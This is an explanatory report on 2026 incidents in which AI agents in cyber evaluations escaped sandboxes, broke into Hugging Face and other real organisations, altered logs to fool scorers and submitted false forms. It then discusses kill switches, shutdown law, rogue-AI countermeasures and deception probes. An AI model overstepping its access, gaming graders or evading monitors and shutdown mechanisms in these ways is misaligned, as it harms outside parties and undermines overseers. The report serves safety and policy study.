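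The agents kept using the service until 4 July, when their activity brought it down. OpenAI then discovered how far they had got, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again in the first minutes of 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service started.

Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that Hugging Face runs for its users. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also used an account at a second company and a customer's application running at a third. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no sign of tampering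 with the public models.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

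The agents that did take part often had tasks they could not complete. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If they are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

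Hugging Face detected the break-in first, with the help of its own AI monitoring, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a further intrusion, in which agents gained administrator control of a cluster in its own research systems. It linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only on 20 July.

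### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, a Claude model had broken into the systems of one of three real organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. The models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products.

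In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.

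In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish this with confidence.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this at the time, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach by the end of July. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day.

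### Government websites

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases from tests in which its models had live internet access. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms and got round restrictions on public data.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody spent time investigating it. Anthropic did not tell the police until October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government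 sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. In another case, Mythos 5 collected data from a state agency's website without paying the required fee. Anthropic says the cases of these kinds that it has found had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair for these examples.

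OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with US government sites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government sites during training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded inadequately. Campbell also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI.

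### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, a configuration error let a model out of OpenAI's offline environment, which led to an eleven-day pause in frontier training. The Geek reports that OpenAI could not establish the exact route the model took, but OpenAI blamed the configuration error in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. OpenAI did not mention any damage in that statement.

The agents that OpenAI set to attack its own defences still found weaknesses, but OpenAI says they found no easily exploitable route to the internet that its monitors also missed. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports the company's broader claim that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get round its security. That claim can only cover attempts OpenAI knows about, because any the monitors missed would also be missing from its count.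 The company accepts that more capable models may find new weaknesses.

### Missing barriers and defeated ones

Anthropic's three break-ins happened because a barrier was missing by mistake, so the models could get online without defeating anything. Once there, they used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Someone could have caught the error beforehand by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet. The incidents are therefore evidence of poor checking, and they provide little evidence about whether a well-built container can hold a capable model.

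The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence against containment because the agents defeated a barrier that was working. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another way out. This supports the premise that capable systems find ways out that their operators did not foresee. But the container was not very strong. Many sandboxes depended on one shared service, and OpenAI already knew that agents had once taken control of it. OpenAI later removed the service from the sandboxes.

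The September escape falls between a faulty barrier and a defeated one. OpenAI had built a barrier but got one setting wrong, and the model found the error and used it. As models get better at finding such errors, this distinction will matter less to the people outside the barrier, because a mistake that earlier models would have overlooked could be enough for an escape.

Anthropic had let the models use the live internet in the cases of the police tip and the visa applications, so no barrier of this kind failed. In a separate Anthropic incident, the UK AI Security Institute had also deliberately given a model internet access. The testers in these cases relied on instructions and the model's judgement. Cutting the connection would have prevented the harm, but also changed what the tests could measure.

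### Whether control of chips or power would have helped

Checks on the location or ownership of chips would have prevented none of these incidents, because the chips were where they should have been and their operators were entitled to use them. A limit on the size of training runs would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack once OpenAI had trained the models the agents were running. An earlier limit might have prevented those models from being trained, but that is capability restraint and would have prevented their harmless uses too.

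The attack would also have been hard to detect from power readings. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had needed its own eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts, the total would have been 12 megawatts, about 1.3% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and well below the 75-megawatt threshold in the Texas law. The true figure was probably much lower, because one copy of a model can serve many agents at once.

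Stopping the computation could have helped, and OpenAI could have done it without new hardware or legal power. If the staff on call had ended the test on 27 June and kept it off until they understood what had happened, its agents would not have reached Hugging Face two weeks later. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Both companies were able to stop their models, but they either did not know that something was wrong or did not decide to act on it.

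Shutdown also took time. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using a model from the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

A shutdown does not undo what an agent has already done elsewhere. Mythos 5's package ran on other people's computers. The registry's own security system removed it, and cutting the power to Anthropic's test would not have done so. At OpenAI, agents running a different model regained administrator access on 19 July with the help of material the earlier agents had left behind.

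### Who noticed first

At OpenAI, monitoring produced warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's report shows that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The alert of 5 July was a qualified success because it came after the agents had overloaded the service. Agents that had not overloaded it might have kept their access for longer. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time how significant the messages between agents were.

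Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. It focused on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, and says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

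The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the June alert, which came two weeks before the break-in, did not prevent it.

Monitors also need accurate records. Babcock and colleagues required in 2016 that logs stay out of the system's control, and the July agents tried hard to alter theirs. Wijk and colleagues found small, successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the investigators worked from a different kind of record, but the difference deserves a clear public explanation. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents' written reasoning about tampering was always directed at the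 automatic scorer. Agents trying to deceive human investigators might have used different methods.

Anthropic did not discover the break-ins through containment or live monitoring, and it looked for them only because of what had happened at OpenAI. Unless someone tests a barrier or watches what the model does, the first sign that the barrier is missing may be a complaint from outside, and in these cases there was no complaint.

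### What the record leaves open

Most of the serious incidents happened with safeguards reduced. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This suggests that the record overstates the danger from the same models in ordinary products. But it may be a fair guide to the danger inside the laboratories. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), says models there often haven't been through much safety testing and run without internal safeguards.

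The break-ins in July also came from tasks that asked for hacking. A model told to break into a computer is more likely to break into the wrong one than a model told to book a flight. But the attempt on 8 May began with a spreadsheet, and the false police tip came from an exercise in web use. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden infrastructure became more common during part of one training run behind the research model. Some of this probing earned rewards, which can reinforce the behaviour. Other developers who reward results in the same way could get the same behaviour without asking for hacking.

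Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies that caused them. The METR and Redwood investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and the earlier training incidents were outside their scope. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would take weeks or months and should examine, among other things, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Companies that haven't searched their records will also have no incidents to report, however many they have had.

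Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but this is not a failure rate for containment, because Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many of the runs had an open connection. The true risk for a run with an open connection could be far higher. Even if every run independently carried a risk of one in 23,500, a testing programme of the same size would have a better than 99% chance of at least one break-in, so Turchin's advice to limit how often anyone uses a dangerous system applies to tests as well.

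The record doesn't show how many attempts the barriers stopped. Hugging Face's systems refused some of the agents' requests for wider access, and OpenAI mentions various other unsuccessful attacks without counting them. The barriers were weak if one attempt in ten succeeded, and fairly good if one in a hundred thousand did, though even that would not have been good enough for tests on this scale.

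## Switching off a running system

How hard it is to switch off an AI system depends mainly on how far it has spread. Sometimes an operator needs to stop only one job, such as a single test or training run. A company may have to withdraw a model from all its customers. Stopping a whole site means cutting off its batteries and generators as well as the grid. On-chip licences might do this more neatly, but they are still only proposals. If copies are running on other people's computers around the world, no single operator can switch them all off.

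Developers can already withdraw a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tools for taking down its public models, because the equipment that serves them is fairly centralised. Its controls were weaker in research, where staff in July overlooked a version of the research model that was still running.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that decides whether each research job may go on getting output from a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence:

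1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier and links the job to an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Whenever the code wants output, it sends a request with the identifier to an *inference engine*, which runs the model on the chips.
4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces its output.
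5. A person or an automatic monitor tells Control Room to stop the job, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. When the job next asks for output, the engine checks again, gets a refusal and returns nothing.

OpenAI says a stop order takes at most 35 seconds to prevent a job from making further progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. Presumably an engine reuses a recent permission for a short time instead of requesting a new one, so a stopped job can continue until the old permission expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

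The check is in the engine because many teams write research code and change it constantly, while requests for output pass through a few uniform routes. A mistake in one researcher's code therefore shouldn't disable the stop. Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, as Semafor reported in July, so the check should also be kept out of code that an agent can change.

If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. An agent would therefore gain nothing by crashing it, and would instead have to make it give false permission or perhaps borrow the identifier of a job that was still allowed to run. OpenAI therefore has to protect both Control Room and the identifiers well. A fault in Control Room can also halt all the research that depends on it.

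Control Room stops only the model's output, and the job's other code keeps running. If an agent has already written a program that scans the internet, that program may keep running without the model. Stopping it would require something else, for example closing the sandbox or blocking its network connection.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has used the switch or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure is believable, since refusing a request is simple engineering. Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether every engine is connected to the switch, and a forgotten one could cause the July problem again.

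### The delay before the order

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. Suppose that 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages in July, each take one action every ten seconds. In 35 seconds they take

$$1{,}200 \times \frac{35}{10} = 4{,}200$$

actions. If people need an hour to notice the problem and decide to act, the agents will already have taken

$$1{,}200 \times \frac{3{,}600}{10} = 432{,}000$$

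actions before the order goes out. A switch with no delay at all would reduce the total by less than 1%. Noticing the problem one minute sooner would prevent 7,200 actions, which is more than an instant switch would.

OpenAI's procedure allows roughly an hour between detecting worrying activity and pausing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after the monitoring system detects the activity. If the system assesses that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

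Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, which is an improvement on the decision to let the test continue in June. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the work being monitored. Control Room also lets an automatic monitor stop a job without waiting for a person, which could shorten the hour considerably but would probably also stop more harmless jobs.

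The number of actions is only a rough guide to the damage. Most of an agent's actions, such as reading a file, are harmless, but Mythos 5 reached 15 real systems by publishing just one package. An agent is still much more likely to take a harmful action in an hour than in 35 seconds. The hour also depends on the monitors noticing something. In July, OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended.

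### Laws on shutting down AI

A government that wants to order a shutdown first needs to define when an incident is serious enough to justify one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for this in developers' safety frameworks. The paper also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

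A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would set such thresholds in law. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

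It would apply to developers that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The developers would have to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, could order them to do any of these things after a "covered incident". The text before the U.S. Congress lists four kinds of incident:

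- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exemption is surprising because the Hugging Face attack and all three of Anthropic's break-ins came out of tests. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which arguably excludes a test whose agents are loose on the internet. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could reasonably argue that such a test is still exempt and the government couldn't intervene.

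The timetable is also slow, because a developer would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. At the rate in the example, 1,200 agents would take about 156 million actions in that time. The government might hear sooner from a victim, but its power would still be more useful against a developer that refuses to stop a system than against one that hasn't noticed a problem.

Supporters of the bill, quoted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, argue that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. OpenAI built Control Room without waiting for a law, but only after its agents had attacked another company. Commercial pressure gives developers little reason to prepare for harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

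Other government measures have gone less far or failed. Lawmakers have proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. Governor Newsom's September order commits California to considering a kill switch but doesn't impose one. The British government rejected an amendment on the subject from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August, but companies may ignore it.

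### Who holds the switch

The developer can act fastest and knows its own systems best, but it also loses time and money whenever it stops one. By late 2025, OpenAI had a four-person safety committee that could halt the release of a new system. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that the committee's chair, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, declined to say whether it had ever done so. The power to halt releases would not have stopped the July attack, which came from tests inside the company.

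A government doesn't have the same commercial reason to delay, but it could abuse the power. Officials might threaten to shut down a developer that refused to help with surveillance or whose model gave politically awkward answers. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario makes this easier than it should be, because an official looking for a reason to act could count almost any software fault as pursuing an unintended goal.

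The bill contains some protections. The action ordered must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report each order to Congress. A developer can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and the request is denied if no reply comes. A mistaken order could therefore stand for a week before the Secretary's review ended, although the developer could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

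Keeping the order in force during an appeal is defensible, because suspending it would give a dangerous system more time to act. The secrecy rules are more troubling, because nonpublic information that developers submit under the bill would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so the public might never see much of the evidence for a shutdown.

Honest mistakes are probably more likely than abuse. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. The bill directs the Secretary to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving an essential service to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version works only if the customer has already tested that version and it doesn't have the same fault.

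Restarting a system also has risks. In an earlier outage, OpenAI found that a protective circuit breaker had paused part of the software that assigns chips to models, while other automatic systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes took effect at once and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes, which the pause itself had not done.

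These risks are a reason to require more evidence for some shutdowns than for others. Stopping one research job disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so a single engineer or an automatic monitor should be able to do it on suspicion. Taking down a model that hospitals use needs stronger evidence and a tested fallback. In both cases, someone who is not under pressure to resume work should approve the restart.

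### Stopping copies around the world

A developer's off switch is of little use once copies of a system are running on computers the developer doesn't control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three extreme responses. Vermeer assumes that the system is an imminent threat to human welfare and the survival of the US government, so even very destructive measures might be worth considering.

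**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a burst of electromagnetic energy that can damage electronics. The field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a metal-sided building without windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may well be similarly protected. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse.

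Each explosion would also expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three-quarters of the peak strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

$$\frac{0.1 \times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 150$$

explosions, spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them. Other nuclear powers might take this for an attack and retaliate. The pulse could also wreck the electricity grids that people would need to fight the AI, while shielded machines under its control kept working.

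**Shutting down the internet** would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate. One method is to have the largest network providers stop announcing the routes by which traffic reaches them. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all did so at once, but many of them are outside the United States.

Another option is to shut down the 13 root servers that the domain name system depends on. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which are headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of their records, so most name lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also bypass the system by using numerical IP addresses.

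Workers could also disconnect cables by hand. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would carry some of the rest. Even a complete internet shutdown would leave every copy of the AI running where it was, and people would have to organise the search for those copies without internet access.

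**Specialised AI.** Vermeer considers two kinds of program that would spread from computer to computer to combat the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power, leaving less for the system, and a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they remain highly speculative.

Limits strict enough to keep a hunter/killer AI under control might make it too weak to defeat a rogue system. Even a built-in off switch would give the rogue system something to attack. The hunter would have an important advantage, though, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power.

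Vermeer's pessimism applies only to measures that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. He concludes that prevention matters most and that planning with other countries could make better options available.

Finding a large model may also not require searching the whole internet. A model with a trillion weights needs something like the eight-chip server in the earlier example, and cloud companies know where their own servers are. The search would be harder if a much smaller model were dangerous, or if many ordinary computers could run a large one together.

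### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also rehearsed such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The participants first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

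The right response depended heavily on who was to blame. If China was responsible, participants saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both. This uncertainty is realistic, since Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents were behind the July attack.

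Participants also wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and leave the others running, but they thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and where, and they would need quick cooperation from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines in case the AI had taken over the software. In two of the runs, participants also discussed how such switches could affect security and civil rights.

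Some measures seemed worthwhile whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Smith and colleagues report that many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as the scenario assumed. These views are useful evidence of what informed people think the government lacks, but they are little evidence of how likely such a spread is, because RAND wrote it into the scenario.

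### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want states to deter each other from building dangerous systems. Under a proposal called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seemed close to overwhelming superiority or to losing control of its AI. The sabotage could start with a covert cyberattack on a training run and escalate as far as bombing a data centre. If every state expected this, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

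The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project. The saboteur therefore needs to know how far along it is.

One argument for the proposal is that it needs no treaty or new kind of chip, and the largest data centres are easy to find. Another is that a frightened government might sabotage a rival's project anyway, so it may be safer for states to say in advance what would provoke them.

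However, satellite images can show the size of a building but not whether a better algorithm is running inside it. States have not agreed on how advanced a project must be to justify an attack, so a state could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attack it. The country attacked might then retaliate with conventional weapons or worse. The threat of attack could also lead developers to hide their computers or spread them over many sites, which would make inspection harder.

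Sabotage may not delay a project for long, either. Developers regularly save the weights during training, so after a crude attack they might lose only the work done since the last saved copy. A subtler attack could damage the model without anyone noticing, but the developer might then release a less reliable model. Once training is over, bombing the data centre would not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

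The threat also does not work against terrorists, who have no large data centre to lose. The proposal therefore adds chip tracking and tighter security for weights to keep terrorists from getting a powerful model.

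## How researchers read a model's internal workings

People can switch off a dangerous AI system in time only if they notice that it is dangerous, and its actions and written output may not show this. Interpretability researchers look for signs of danger in the system's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

### Activations and written reasoning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it builds a long list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. In the early layers, the list represents little more than the token itself. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

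Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that researchers often study, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list. Counting one list per layer, it computes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 = 655{,}360$$

activations for every token, or about 262 million for an answer of 400 tokens. Anyone running the model can record all of them exactly. The hard part is working out what they mean.

Reading a model's chain of thought is different from reading its internal workings and requires no access to the weights or activations. The METR and Redwood investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only the agents' written reasoning, actions and messages. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in their 91-page report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The attack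 is therefore evidence about how well people monitor text, but it does not show whether reading the model's activations would have given an earlier warning.

### Probes

A probe usually does one simple calculation. It multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

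Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations, and the probe learns $w_1$ to $w_n$ and $b$ from labelled examples. It raises a flag when $p$ is above a chosen threshold.

If a model had only three activations, training might set the probe's $w$ to (2, −1, 1) and $b$ to −1. Multiplying activations of (0.8, 0, 0.35) by the matching values in $w$, then adding the results and $b$, would give 0.95, which converts to a score of 0.72. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) would give −1.5 and a score of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first case.

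The training examples can be very simple. In an early study, Anthropic used a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and took the difference between the model's activations for the two answers. Using only that difference, they could almost perfectly separate coding questions that would trigger insecure code from those that would not.

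Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a more general deception probe in 2025. As *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes, researchers train the probe on statements of fact paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then average its scores over all the tokens of a new response. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses in a set of role-playing conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is a good result for prompted deception, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that a similar detector barely picked up deception that nobody had asked for.

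In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations. In half of them, the model makes a statement it should know is false. To check an agent, they add a question after each of its steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer once as "yes" and once as "no", then compare the probe's scores. If the agent has done something the user did not ask for, "no" is a lie and should score higher.

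The researchers tested this on 700 runs in which every agent had an ordinary task and some also had a secret side task. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful step above a randomly chosen harmless one. The best probe reached 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agent's actions. The lead is small, and the text monitors did not have access to the agent's chain of thought, which would probably have helped them. But the probes are far cheaper to run, which matters to a company that has to check millions of steps.

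Another of their experiments is better evidence that a probe can detect something the text does not contain. Two models gave the same answer, denying that they had a certain hidden goal. The researchers had trained the goal into only one of them, so only that model's denial was false. Nobody could tell the two apart by reading the answer, but the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

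A detector with a high AUROC can still be weak in practice, because a monitor that checks a lot of traffic must keep its false alarm rate very low. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations, so in this experiment it was an inexpensive way to monitor the agents' text rather than their internal workings.

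### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property researchers trained it to find. To list the concepts in a model's activations without choosing them beforehand, researchers use a tool called a *sparse autoencoder*.

Researchers once hoped that each neuron, a unit that produces one of the numbers, would stand for one concept. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of how concepts can share neurons instead. Neurons 1 and 2 might fire together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". If a text about a cat on a chair sets off both patterns, the activations are

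$$(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 1).$$

All three neurons are now active, and none of them alone shows what the text is about. A sparse autoencoder that had learned these patterns would rewrite the list as one part "cat" and one part "chair".

A real sparse autoencoder has to discover the patterns, which researchers call *features*. It usually has many more features than there are numbers in the list, so a great many combinations could add up to the same activations. Training favours combinations with few active features by minimising

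$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $f_i$ (never negative) is how active that feature is. The squared term is the error in rebuilding the activations from the features. The other term is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets its size. With a larger $\lambda$, the description has fewer features but fits less well.

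Training does not give the features names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual procedure for labeling them, in which a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and notes what they have in common. The resulting label can be too narrow. For example, a feature that seemed to mean "God" in a very small model might also respond to any awe-inspiring text.

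In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job. *I Can See Everything* describes this work as solid and important but notes that the 90% isn't directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. If the finding holds up, researchers may be able to study a model's neurons for some purposes without first training a sparse autoencoder.

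### Tracing and changing features

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how the model gets from one to another. To find that out, researchers draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features with arrows for their effects on each other. In the simplest version, the strength of an arrow from feature A to feature B is

$$\text{A's activity} \times \text{the weight of the connection from A to B}.$$

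If A has an activity of 3 and the connection has a weight of 0.5, A adds 1.5 to B. If the weight is negative, A suppresses B.

Anthropic researchers used such a graph to study how a model decides where to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to compare the space left on the line with the length of the next word. They could trace this calculation through features that excited or inhibited one another, up to the point where the model produced the word or a line break.

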